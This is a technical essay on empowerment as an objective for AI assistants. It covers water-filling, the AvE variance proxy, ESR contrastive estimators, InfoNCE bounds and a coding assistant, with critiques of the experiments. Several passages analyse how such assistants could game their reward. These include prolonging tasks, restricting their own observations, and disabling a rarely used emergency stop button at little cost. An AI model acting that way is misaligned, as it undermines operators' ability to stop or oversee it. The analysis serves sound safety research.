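The best division of P is pᵢ = max(w − 1/σᵢ², 0), with w set so that the shares add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling, because water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor also fills the deepest parts first. If the gains are 2 and 1 and P = 1, the stronger direction gets 0.875 and the weaker one 0.125, for a capacity of 1.17 bits. With P = 0.5, the stronger direction gets all of it and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

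Earlier researchers derived G from known equations, but Zhao and colleagues learn it from recorded starting states, action sequences and end states. Neural networks translate the states and actions into new coordinates. They are trained so that a matrix predicts the end state well in these coordinates and the original data can be recovered from them. The formula then gives the capacity, so there is no need to train a source or an action decoder.

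They compared their Gaussian method with Mohamed and Rezende's and with Karl and colleagues' 2017 version. All three moved a ball to the centre of a box, but only the Gaussian method consistently balanced a pendulum upright. When the pendulum was shown only as images, the Gaussian method, unlike Mohamed and Rezende's, gave the upright position a high empowerment value. It also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, with a horizon of 64 steps, and its estimates varied less across ten training runs.

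This comparison favours the Gaussian method in one respect. The reference values for the pendulum came from a linear approximation of its equations over three steps, so they rely on the method's own main assumption. The methods' outputs were on different scales, and the researchers compared normalised maps of empowerment. The experiments therefore test whether each method identifies where empowerment is high or low, but provide little evidence about whether its values in bits are correct.

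A linear approximation can also miss control entirely. If a heavy door doesn't move under a light push but opens under a hard one, a channel matrix derived from small actions would give the person no control over the door. Unlike the Barber-Agakov bound, the approximation can also overestimate control, for example by extending the effect of a small push past the point where a wall would stop the object.

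In April 2026, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extended water-filling to several agents. Each agent treats the effects of the others' actions as extra noise and recalculates its best division of P, repeating until no agent's division changes. The calculation requires the equations of motion, the sensor noise and every agent's action limit, and it assumes that actions are small and Gaussian. In a simulated flock, 125 agents each maximised their own empowerment. Their average empowerment stayed well above its level under the usual rule of aligning with neighbours, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

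### A loose bound can reverse a ranking

An assistant compares states, so it matters whether the error is the same in each. Suppose it can bring about either of two states. In state X, the person has four actions with distinguishable results, and therefore 2 bits of empowerment. In state Y, the person has three such actions, and therefore 1.58 bits. In both states, the source distribution gives each available action equal probability.

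The decoder has learned Y perfectly, so its bound there is the full 1.58 bits. In X, it gives the correct action a probability of only 0.5, so the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. Both figures are valid lower bounds, but the assistant prefers Y because its bound is higher, which leaves the person with one fewer option than in X.

A lower bound protects against overstating the control in a single state, but an assistant that uses it to compare two states can still rank them wrongly. The ranking is correct only if the gap between the bound and the true empowerment in X exceeds the gap in Y by less than the true difference in empowerment, which is 0.42 bits here. X ranks higher only if the decoder gives the correct action a probability above 0.75, the ratio of three actions to four. If the gap were the same in every state, the ranking would be correct regardless of the gap's size.

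A decoder is likely to be worst where it has the least data. Gregor and colleagues ran into this problem with their labelled options. When the agent reached a new state, the decoder hadn't yet learned which options led there and usually guessed wrong, so the reward was low and the agent learned to avoid places that might have increased its control. An assistant with the same weakness would steer people away from unfamiliar situations and so collect little of the data that could correct its decoder.

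The size of the gap is hard to check because it depends on the true probabilities that the decoder replaces. A low score in a state can mean that the actions lead to the same results or that the decoder can't tell the results apart. Training the decoder on more examples from that state can help separate the two explanations. If the score on fresh examples then rises substantially, much of the apparent lack of control was the decoder's error. If it doesn't rise, either explanation could still be right, since the decoder may be too simple to learn the difference.

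### When the actions belong to someone else

Researchers designed these methods mostly for an agent that raises its own empowerment. Such an agent can try any action, and its own program sets the probability of each one, so the term H(A | s) in the bound is known exactly. An assistant that learns from a person's ordinary behaviour has to estimate that term too, and the result is an estimate of effective empowerment.

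Suppose the assistant learns a model π̂(a | s) of how the person acts and uses it in place of the person's true behaviour. On average, the estimate is then

E[log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π̂(a | s)] = mutual information − decoder error + behaviour-model error,

where both errors are average divergences and can't be negative. The decoder's error lowers the estimate, but the error in the model of the person raises it, so the result is no longer a lower bound. For example, a person always leaves a building by the left door because the right one is locked. If the assistant's model gives each door 50% and its decoder correctly infers the left door from the street outside, the estimate is 1 bit. The person has no choice of door at all. An analyst with a simulator can avoid this error by choosing the actions artificially, but then has to decide which of them the person could really carry out.

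Labelled options are even harder to transfer, because an artificial agent can record which option it is following, but a log of a person's behaviour contains only their actions.

A low score also means something different when an assistant estimates a person's control instead of its own. Gregor and his co-authors count only the options that an agent knows how to use, since an option it can't learn is of no use to it. When an agent estimates its own control, a low score in a new state can therefore reflect a real lack of skill. But a person may know how to use a tool that is new to the assistant's decoder, and the low score then reflects only the assistant's inexperience.

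The assistant's own learning adds another source of error. Each change in its behaviour alters the person's channel and can leave the decoder out of date. A new way of helping may look worse than the old one simply because the decoder was trained on the old one.

In one experiment in *Multi-Agent Empowerment*, an agent acts to increase another's empowerment. An elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. When the right-hand agent acted to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum reached the upright position across a much wider range of motor strengths than when both agents acted for themselves. The helper had the equations of motion and its partner's torque limit, and the researchers had chosen to measure the partner's control over its own angle. An assistant working with a person would have to estimate the dynamics and the person's abilities,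 and someone would still have to choose which outcome to measure the person's control over.

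## Measuring the spread of simulated outcomes instead

An assistant that learns while someone is using it has little time to train decoders or compute capacities. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) therefore gave up some accuracy for speed. Their assistant simulates a few random futures from the current state and measures how far apart they end. They believe theirs was the first method to use empowerment successfully with real people. With its help, people landed a simulated spacecraft about twice as often. But the score can be high even when the person controls very little, because outcomes can be widely spread for other reasons.

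### The reward and the proxy

The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Its reward has two parts:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h).

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human. R_original covers what the designers want regardless of the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the human's estimated empowerment, and c_emp sets its weight.

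Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, and opening A and D too adds nothing. A robot that guessed the person's destination might open only B when they wanted C.

On a small grid, the assistant can estimate empowerment by counting the states that simulated runs reach. For continuous worlds, Du and colleagues use a proxy:

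1. Start the simulator in the current state.
2. Take T random actions and record the final state.
3. Do this N times from the same starting state.
4. Put the numbers that describe the final states into one list and compute its variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

The procedure imitates the sparse sampling of Salge and colleagues, but it uses variance because counting distinct end states means little in a continuous world.

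Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes noise that is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of the actions. A simple case shows why. Suppose the outcome is a single number with a Gaussian spread. If V is its total variance under random actions and σ² is the part due to noise, the actions carry

½ log₂(V/σ²)

bits of information about the outcome. When σ² is the same in every state, a larger V always means more information, so variance ranks the states correctly. As a check, *AvE* compares the proxy with the known empowerment of a pendulum. Both are highest when the pendulum is upright and low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. The researchers left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work.

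Even when variance ranks states correctly, differences in variance are not proportional to differences in empowerment. Doubling the spread multiplies the variance by four but adds only 1 bit. This matters because the assistant maximises an average. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the assistant can choose between a gamble and a safe course. The gamble leads with equal probability to a state with V = 100 or a state with V = 1, where the person controls nothing. The safe course always leads to a state with V = 36. An assistant that maximises average variance would choose the gamble, which averages 50.5 against 36. But the safe course gives more empowerment, at 2.58 bits against an average of 1.66 for the gamble.

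### Moving blocks on a grid

The first experiment compared empowerment with goal inference. A simulated human tries to walk straight to a goal on a grid, but blocks too heavy for the human to move stand in the way. The assistant can push a block to any adjacent free square. It can see the human and the blocks but not the goal. To estimate empowerment, it samples 1,000 simulated runs and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the human and the blocks.

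The rival assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every move the human makes. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the human hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the mean number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Human boxed in at the centre | Human trapped in a corner |
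|---|---|---|
| Counted empowerment | 100%, 4.8 | 100%, 5.24 |
| Variance proxy | 100%, 6.71 | 99%, 8.79 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 2.57 | 100%, 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55%, 3.3 | 92%, 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50%, 2.27 | 90%, 4.35 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 | 100%, 4.1 |

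Goal inference is the better method when the list of goals is short and correct. When every square was a candidate, the human never reached the goal in half of the trials. The average of 2.27 steps is even lower than with the short list, but it leaves out those failed trials.

Those failures all happen because the assistant, mistaken or unsure about the goal, puts a block on top of it. The human then waits on the next square, and because they have stopped moving, the assistant learns nothing more. An assistant that raised empowerment would move the block, since the block takes away one of the human's options. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods. The variance proxy occasionally blocks the goal too, which explains its one failure in the corner trials.

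The simulated human makes these results look more decisive than they are. A real person who found a block on their goal would probably walk around it, point at it or complain, and any of these would give a goal-inferring assistant something to learn from. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, also observed that in both test environments, more reachable states directly improve the chance of success. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later used harder versions of the grid.

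### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very difficult. Du and colleagues added a copilot, a program that receives the player's input. The copilot replaces that input only when it rates the player's action worse than the best available one by more than a set margin.

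The copilot's reward depended on landing at the right site. The copilot received the lander's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the site's location. One version's reward also included the empowerment bonus, which was the variance of the lander's final positions over 10 random rollouts, multiplied by 0.001. The researchers chose this weight after trying values from 0.00001 to 10.

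The researchers first paired the copilots with four deliberately flawed computer pilots. The bonus helped most with a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time. That pilot landed 8.5% of attempts with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. Landings rose from 2.8% to 10.8% for a pilot that only steered sideways, and from 5.9% to 9.7% for one that did nothing. A pilot with slow reactions landed slightly less often with the empowerment copilot, at 37.3% compared with 38.4%. These figures are for the best copilot they found for each pilot, so a typical copilot would do worse.

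Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 rounds of practice. The researchers varied which copilot came first and didn't tell the players how the two differed. Players landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot (p < 0.0001).

The players' own ratings are less clear. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement" rose from 3.6 to 4.7, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions (p = 0.025 before correction, 0.175 after). The rating for how often the copilot overrode useful inputs fell from 5.35 to 4.5, which was also not significant. The one clear difference was that players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 compared with 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). Their comments suggest that it steadied the lander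 but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

The study therefore shows that the bonus helped people succeed at one task, but not whether it gave them more control. This is partly because the rollouts send random actions straight to the lander, bypassing the copilot. The score thus measures how controllable the lander is from a given position, whoever is flying it. If the copilot ignored all the player's inputs, the player's empowerment would be zero, but the score for that position would be the same. When Du and colleagues set the weight too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

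The copilot may also have had some knowledge of the player's goal. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the last 20 inputs could help it work out where the player wanted to land, and the landing reward gave it a reason to do so. Both copilots had this information, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the experiment doesn't show that the bonus would be enough by itself. Another reviewer doubted that the copilots learned much from the people. Each had trained for 500 rounds with the slow-reacting computer pilot before its 50 rounds with a person, and the study didn't test the copilots as they were before those 50 rounds.

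A comparison with a simpler bonus would also have been useful. The empowerment copilot slowed the craft and kept it stable, but a direct reward for low speed and little tilt might have done the same. The researchers see it as an advantage that stability emerged without such a reward, which would matter most in tasks where nobody knows in advance what to reward.

### Where variance and capacity part

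Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment depends on how many of them the person can choose between. Suppose that in one location a person can reach two points, −10 and +10, and the rollouts end at each equally often. The variance is 100 and the person has 1 bit of empowerment. In another location, they can reach any of 21 evenly spaced points from −5 to 5, and the rollouts again end at each equally often. The variance is only 9.2, but empowerment is 4.4 bits. An assistant that relied on variance would take the person to the first location.

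Chance makes the disagreement between variance and empowerment worse. If a person can step to −1 or 1, the variance is 1 and empowerment is 1 bit. If a random wind then moves the person two squares left, two squares right or not at all, with equal probability, the left step can end at −3, −1 or 1 and the right step at −1, 1 or 3. The variance rises to 3.67, but empowerment falls to 0.33 bits because two times in three the person ends at −1 or 1, where an observer can't tell which step they took.

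The proxy can't separate the two sources of spread because it adds them together:

Var(S′) = Var(E[S′ | A]) + E[Var(S′ | A)].

The first term on the right is the variance between the average results of different actions. The second is the average variance that remains once the action is fixed. In the wind, they are 1 and 2.67. An assistant could estimate them separately by running each random sequence of actions several times, which takes more simulation. If it then treated the outcomes as Gaussian, it would estimate ½ log₂(1 + 1/2.67), or 0.23 bits, which is much closer to the true value than an estimate based on the raw variance.

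A NeurIPS reviewer raised the same problem using the example of crossing a road. A person who uses a pedestrian crossing will almost certainly reach the other side, whereas walking into traffic can end in many ways, so walking into traffic would score higher by variance alone. The reviewer asked what a wheelchair would do if it used the proxy to empower its occupant. Du and colleagues acknowledge that noise that varies between states can mislead their measure. The conference's meta-review (2020) lists the assumption of uniform noise as one of the paper's clear limitations, though it recommends acceptance.

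The score also depends on how the state is described. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, although the person's control is unchanged. If the state also includes an angle, the choice of units determines whether position or angle dominates the score. The published algorithm, if followed literally, also puts all the coordinates into one list. If ten runs all end at x = 0 and y = 10, the list holds ten zeros and ten tens, and its variance is 25 even though every run ended in the same place. Computing the variance of each coordinate separately avoids this.

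Random actions also explore a smaller area than a person could. Someone who takes 100 random steps left or right ends within 20 squares of the start about 95% of the time, because most of the steps cancel out. Unlocking a door 50 squares away would therefore hardly change the score, though the person could walk straight to it. Ten rollouts also give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the final positions follow a normal distribution, the estimate's standard error is nearly half the true variance. Training can average out this error over many visits to similar states, but it can't correct for the cancelling steps or the wind.

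### Counting states without seeing actions

Du and colleagues need a simulator that they can start from the person's current state. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, instead train an assistant to maximise the number of states that another agent can reach in the future, for example by opening a door for it. The assistant can estimate this number by watching how the other agent's state changes, without knowing that agent's goal or actions.

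If an assistant sees someone go from the hall to the kitchen one day and from the kitchen to the garden on another, it can count the garden as two steps from the hall. Franzmeyer and colleagues define discrete choice as the number of states the other agent can reach, entropic choice as the entropy of its future state, and immediate choice as the entropy of its next action.

In three simulated environments, assistants trained this way performed about as well as assistants trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. The agents they helped were also programs, so the experiments don't show how well the measure tracks a person's control.

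Counting the possible end points removes the effect of distance, since two far-apart points count as two and 21 nearby ones as 21. But the count still includes points the person reaches only by chance. In the wind, the person can end at any of four points instead of two, so the count doubles even though the person's control falls by two-thirds.

| Situation | Variance | log₂ of states reached | Empowerment (bits) |
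|---|---|---|---|
| Two points at ±10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 points from −5 to 5 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Two steps, no wind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps, random wind | 3.7 | 2 | 0.33 |

Entropic choice has the same weakness, and it rises from 1 to 1.92 bits in the wind. Empowerment subtracts H(S′|A), the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. An assistant that never observes the actions can't calculate that term. The states alone could equally come from a person who has four reliable moves and no wind, and whose empowerment is 2 bits.

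Estimates based on watching the other agent also depend on what it happens to do, so a door it never uses looks the same as a locked one. Random rollouts in a simulator would include attempts to open the door, which would show whether it is locked.

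## Learning from observed behaviour which futures a person's actions lead to

An assistant can learn how a person's actions relate to later states by recording both. If it saw only where the person ended up, it couldn't separate control from chance. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Vivek Myers and colleagues train neural networks on such records and use the result to reward an assistant. Their method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) because it describes each situation by the states likely to follow it. ESR needs no simulator or list of possible goals to estimate effective empowerment, which is the control that people exercise in their actual behaviour.

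### From recorded behaviour to a reward

Training starts with runs in which the person and the assistant act in the same environment. The method picks a moment in a run and pairs it with the state a random number of steps later. At γ = 0.9, that state is one step ahead 10% of the time and more than 20 steps ahead 12% of the time, so the pairs cover both immediate and delayed effects.

Three neural networks turn these records into lists of numbers, called representations:

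- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the current state and the actions of both the assistant and the human.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the current state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the human's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The method scores a pair by taking the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The InfoNCE objective, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), trains the networks to give true pairs higher scores than mismatched ones. For each present situation in a batch of N pairs, each of the N later states gets a probability proportional to e raised to its score. If the true later state scores 2 and three others score 0, its probability is e²/(e² + 3), or 71%. Training increases this probability. Myers and colleagues use a symmetrised version, which adds the reverse task of finding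 the present situation that belongs to a given later state.

To do well at both tasks, the networks have to learn how much more likely a later state is after this particular situation than it is in general. With perfect training, the two scores are

φ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺)] − log C₁

φ′ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺)] − log C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels P(s⁺) and leaves

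log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R)] + log(C₂/C₁).

This log ratio is positive when the human's action made the later state more likely, and negative when it made that state less likely. For example, the lamp switch misfires 10% of the time. Suppose it is used equally often in both positions, and the lamp is lit in a quarter of all recorded states. When the person switches the lamp on and it lights, the first score, ignoring the constants, is log₂(0.9/0.25), or 1.85 bits, and the second is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit, so the difference is 0.85 bits. When the switch misfires, the difference is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. With nine successes for every misfire, the average difference is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information.

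The assistant is trained by reinforcement learning, with the difference between the two scores as its reward. In each round, it acts alongside the person, stores the run, updates the three networks and then adjusts its own behaviour. It also counts later rewards, at a discount. A version that considered only the current step did far worse in the grid experiments.

The method requires an assistant that can observe the person's actions and that learns by trial and error while working with them. It also assumes that the assistant and the person have the same view of the state, and the researchers warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the reward.

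### How far to trust the score

InfoNCE can also give a lower bound on mutual information, equal to log₂ N plus the average log₂ probability of the true match, where N is the number of examples per batch. No probability exceeds 1, so with 256 examples the bound can't exceed 8 bits. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that the bound underestimates mutual information even when the true value is well below that ceiling. When the true value is 2 bits, the bound can reach at most 1.19 bits with 4 examples and 1.93 bits with 64. For a true value of 8 bits and a batch of 256, their formula gives a limit of 7 bits.

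ESR's reward is the log ratio, which has no such cap. In principle, the best score for a pair is the same at any batch size, apart from the constant. But large values are hard to learn precisely. If a later state is 4,096 times as likely after one situation as in general, its log ratio is 12 bits, and a well-trained network assigns it a probability of about 94% against 255 alternatives. A score of 14 bits, 2 too high, would raise that probability only to 98.5%, so training does little to correct the error.

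The log ratio isn't a guaranteed bound either, because it is the difference between two learned scores, and an error in either score can make it too high or too low. Under the limit that McAllester and Stratos proved, an estimate that can exceed the cap can't also be a guaranteed bound.

The unknown constants cause a separate problem. Ryu and colleagues show that the one-directional form of InfoNCE learns the ratio only up to an arbitrary factor, which can differ between states. If the factor were larger in some states, the assistant could get more reward by steering towards them, even if the person had no more control there. The symmetrised version helps because its reverse task penalises a factor that varies between states. With perfect training, only a single constant remains, the same for every state.

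Myers and colleagues say that this constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, which is true when every run has the same length. But if a run ends as soon as the person reaches a goal, a positive constant at every step rewards the assistant for prolonging the task.

Ryu and colleagues propose a remedy called an anchor. They sometimes give the network a batch with no true match and train it to recognise this. Multiplying all the ratios by the same factor would then make the network's answers wrong, so it has to learn the ratios' actual size. This method gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information in their tests. Applying the anchor to both of ESR's scores would in principle remove the two constants.

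ESR also measures something slightly different from the effective empowerment in its definition, because both scores take the assistant's action as given. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever the person's switch and the assistant's switch are in different positions. Both choose at the same moment, the assistant at random. The lamp is lit half the time whatever the person does, so they have no control over it. But for any given position of the assistant's switch, the person's choice determines whether the lamp is lit, so the score is 1 bit. The researchers kept the assistant's action in both representations because leaving it out made learning worse, especially in grids with many blocks. They suggest including it reduces noise in the estimate.

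Their geometric interpretation of the score also needs a correction. Each action leads to its own distribution of later states, and the paper equates mutual information with the divergence between the average distribution and the one furthest from it. Mutual information is instead the average of the divergences for all the actions (the scores in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm), weighted by how often the person takes each action. This average equals the largest divergence only when the person's action probabilities achieve capacity. Suppose someone leaves a building by the right-hand door one day in ten and by the left-hand door otherwise. The divergence is 3.32 bits for the right door and 0.15 bits for the left, so the average is 0.47 bits. The largest divergence is more than three times the 1 bit of control that two doors can provide. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues,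 2026), written by a team that includes three of the original researchers, defines effective empowerment as the average and states the equality only for the optimum.

### Does more effective empowerment mean more reward?

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward function, which the assistant doesn't know. Myers and colleagues offer a theorem to justify that use. Under certain assumptions,

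√E_eff ≤ (β/e) · J,

where J is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all the goals they might have. E_eff is the discounted total of effective empowerment in nats. The theorem treats people as noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always. The coefficient β sets how consistent they are. At β = 10, an action worth 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely.

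Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum average reward of (e/β) √E_eff. At β = 10, an effective empowerment of 1 nat implies an average reward of at least 0.27, and doubling that minimum takes 4 nats. The minimum falls as people become more consistent, to 0.027 at β = 100 for the same 1 nat. The guarantee is weaker for consistent people, but this doesn't mean they get less reward.

It also assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over states. Real goals are far more concentrated. A cook cares whether the soup burns but hardly cares which of forty hooks the ladle hangs on. The researchers acknowledge that other distributions of rewards would need a correction in favour of the states people are more likely to want. And because J is an average over goals, it can be high even when the assistant gives poor help to someone whose goal limits their other options. The researchers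 give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves it fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised empowerment might work against that decision.

The theorem also requires that every state stays reachable, so it doesn't cover deleted files, broken bones or most other irreversible losses that a good assistant should prevent. The assumption holds automatically in a simulation that keeps restarting from randomly chosen states, but not in a person's life.

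The theorem concerns the limit as γ approaches 1 in a world where every state stays reachable. In that limit, the state in the distant future no longer depends directly on the current action, but the two still share information because both depend on the person's goal. The proof therefore bounds effective empowerment by the information that actions carry about the goal, which is zero for a person with one fixed goal. At γ = 0.9, actions can affect the later state directly, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

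One step of the published proof also appears to need more support. A lemma shows that the actions carry at most (β/e)² nats of information about the goal when the best action is worth 1 and the worst 0. The proof then replaces that maximum of 1 with the average value the person obtains, which gives a stricter limit. For example, suppose a person chooses between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. At β = 1, the person picks the good action 73% of the time. Their choice carries 0.111 nats about which action is good, but the stricter limit is only 0.072. Unless the assumption about uniform rewards rules out such cases, the theorem is better treated as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

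Ji and colleagues prove a different bound for a single agent with a set of skills, each a way of behaving. The agent learns what is rewarding, then picks its best skill. If the rewards of different states are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance equal to the number of states, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information between skill and later state, in nats. This bound doesn't require noisy rationality or a very long horizon.

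The researchers stress that this is "a bound, not a ranking result", but an assistant needs a ranking. Suppose a person in one place can aim for either of two outcomes and gets the intended one 90% of the time. In another place, they can aim for any of three and succeed 70% of the time, with the misses divided equally between the other two. If they choose each target equally often, the mutual information is 0.53 bits in the first place and 0.40 bits in the second, so an assistant that maximised mutual information would choose the first. But if each outcome's reward comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a person who always aims for the best outcome earns slightly less in the first place, averaging 0.45 compared with 0.47 in the second.

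The link can fail completely when some states matter more than others. Ji and colleagues prove that in this case mutual information can be arbitrarily large even though choosing among the skills brings almost no reward. The same can happen in continuous worlds, even if rewards vary smoothly from place to place. For example, a person who can move a chair to any of a million positions within a centimetre has about 20 bits of control, but would be nearly equally comfortable in all of them.

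### Experiments with simulated people

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on the block-moving grid from *AvE*, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and the variance proxy reached similar rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more, and the variance proxy did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Two other methods, one that inferred the human's goal and one that inferred their reward function, also failed on all but the easiest version.

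The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and the networks took images of the kitchen as input. A program trained to copy recorded behaviour (behavioural cloning) played the human's role. This program collected and cooked ingredients, while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The scores below are average rewards.

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
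|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

ESR scored highest in every layout. The random assistant is a more informative comparison than the variance proxy, which did so badly that beating it means little. In the Cramped Room, the proxy earned less than a tenth as much as the random assistant, so it must have been hindering play. ESR beat the random assistant by 32% in that layout, 21% in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% in the Coordination Ring, though the last lead is only 2.4 points. The lead in Asymmetric Advantages is the least certain, at 12.6 points with a reported margin of ±5.4 on ESR's own score. The comparison doesn't include an assistant trained directly on the game's reward, which would have shown how much of the possible help ESR provided.

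The assistant's behaviour in the Coordination Ring fits the objective well. It learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Finishing the nearly full pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following the human made the human's choice of pot matter more.

All the humans in these experiments were programs, which the researchers list as a limitation. A real cook might change their habits after working with the assistant for a while, or get irritated if it followed them from pot to pot. The researchers also judged the assistant by the reward it helped to earn, which doesn't test whether the score measures control accurately.

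A closely related estimator has since had such a test. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) subtract two contrastive scores in the same way to measure how much control AI agents have in text-based games. They compared the results with values counted directly from the agents' runs in three grid layouts and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94, so the estimator ordered the states largely correctly. The typical error for a state was 0.06 bits on the grids and 0.16 bits in the puzzle. The puzzle error is large, since agents averaged only about 0.3 bits in a similar version. The training objective is one-directional, so it can leave offsets that vary between situations. Some of the estimates are also negative, which mutual information can't be. The method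 is therefore more reliable for comparing states than for measuring control in bits.

### Abilities a person holds in reserve

Myers and colleagues see a benefit in measuring actual behaviour, because the assistant then helps people reach the states they seek instead of every possible state. But an ability the person rarely uses then counts for almost nothing, however important it is.

An emergency stop button gives the operator 1 bit of control over whether a machine keeps running. If the operator presses it once in a thousand steps, the button adds at most 0.011 bits to effective empowerment at each step, and if they never press it, it adds nothing. An assistant that disabled the button would lose very little reward. It could more than make up the loss by letting the operator choose between two display colours, provided they used both equally often. The button's effect would also be slow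 to learn, because about three-quarters of batches of 256 examples would contain no presses.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment with a mountain. A hiker at the summit can take any of several trails down, so their empowerment is highest there, and an agent that maximises empowerment climbs to the top and stays. Effective empowerment counts the choice of trail only for hikers who actually take different trails down.

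A lack of skill lowers the score just as a lack of interest does. Song and colleagues added boxes to a grid and disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and compared effective empowerment with the capacity computed by the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. As the games became harder, effective empowerment fell further below capacity, and the agents' rewards fell too. The score is useful for judging how competent an agent already is, but an assistant relying on it would place little value on preserving a tool that its user was still learning to operate.

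Later work also uses effective empowerment to measure harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses it to represent what a person can do and treats a decrease as a loss of agency. By this measure, locking a fire exit does not harm people who have never used it.

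## Estimating empowerment when people and assistants work in text

ESR learns by acting alongside a person for many rounds. A simulated person can take part for as long as training takes, but few human programmers would put up with an assistant that was still learning. Ellis and colleagues, who include all the developers of ESR, therefore train a coding assistant on finished programs. Their method, Empower, uses a language model to find the predictable stretches of a program, and trains the assistant to write those and leave the rest to the programmer. It does not compute mutual information.

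### A coding session as a decision process

The state is the program so far. The programmer can accept a suggestion, reject it, or end the session. Suppose the program ends with `for i in range(` and the assistant proposes `len(nums)):`. If the programmer accepts, the new state is the old text followed by the suggestion and one token the programmer types. If they reject it, the new state is the old text followed by just their own token.

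With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the programmer has about 100,000 possible actions at each step, because any token can follow either an acceptance or a rejection. No log could cover all of them, but Empower only requires an estimate of how predictable the programmer's actual text was.

### How the algorithm chooses what to complete

To make one training example, the algorithm follows these steps:

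1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a pretrained language model to compute the probability of each token that the programmer wrote after the cut.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and take the negative logarithm of the product. A stretch with a probability of 50% scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 25% scores 2 bits.
4. Keep the longest stretch whose score is below a threshold η, and train the assistant to produce it.

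In symbols, the length of the stretch is the largest i for which

−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

where π̂ is the language model's probability.

Suppose a programmer has written a loop that adds up a list of numbers, and the cut falls after `for i in range(`. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Probability (invented) | Probability of the whole stretch | Score in bits |
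|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| `nums` | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| `)):` | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| new line and indent | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| `total` | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.91 |
| `+=` | 0.90 | 0.24 | 2.07 |
| `nums[i]` | 0.85 | 0.20 | 2.30 |

With η = 0.32, the value used in the simulated experiments, the stretch must have a probability above 80%, so it ends just before `total`. The assistant learns to finish the line that sets up the loop and to stop where the programmer decides what the loop does. With η = 4, the value used in the study with people, the probability only has to be above about 6%, so the stretch runs on through `total += nums[i]` and the assistant learns to make that decision too.

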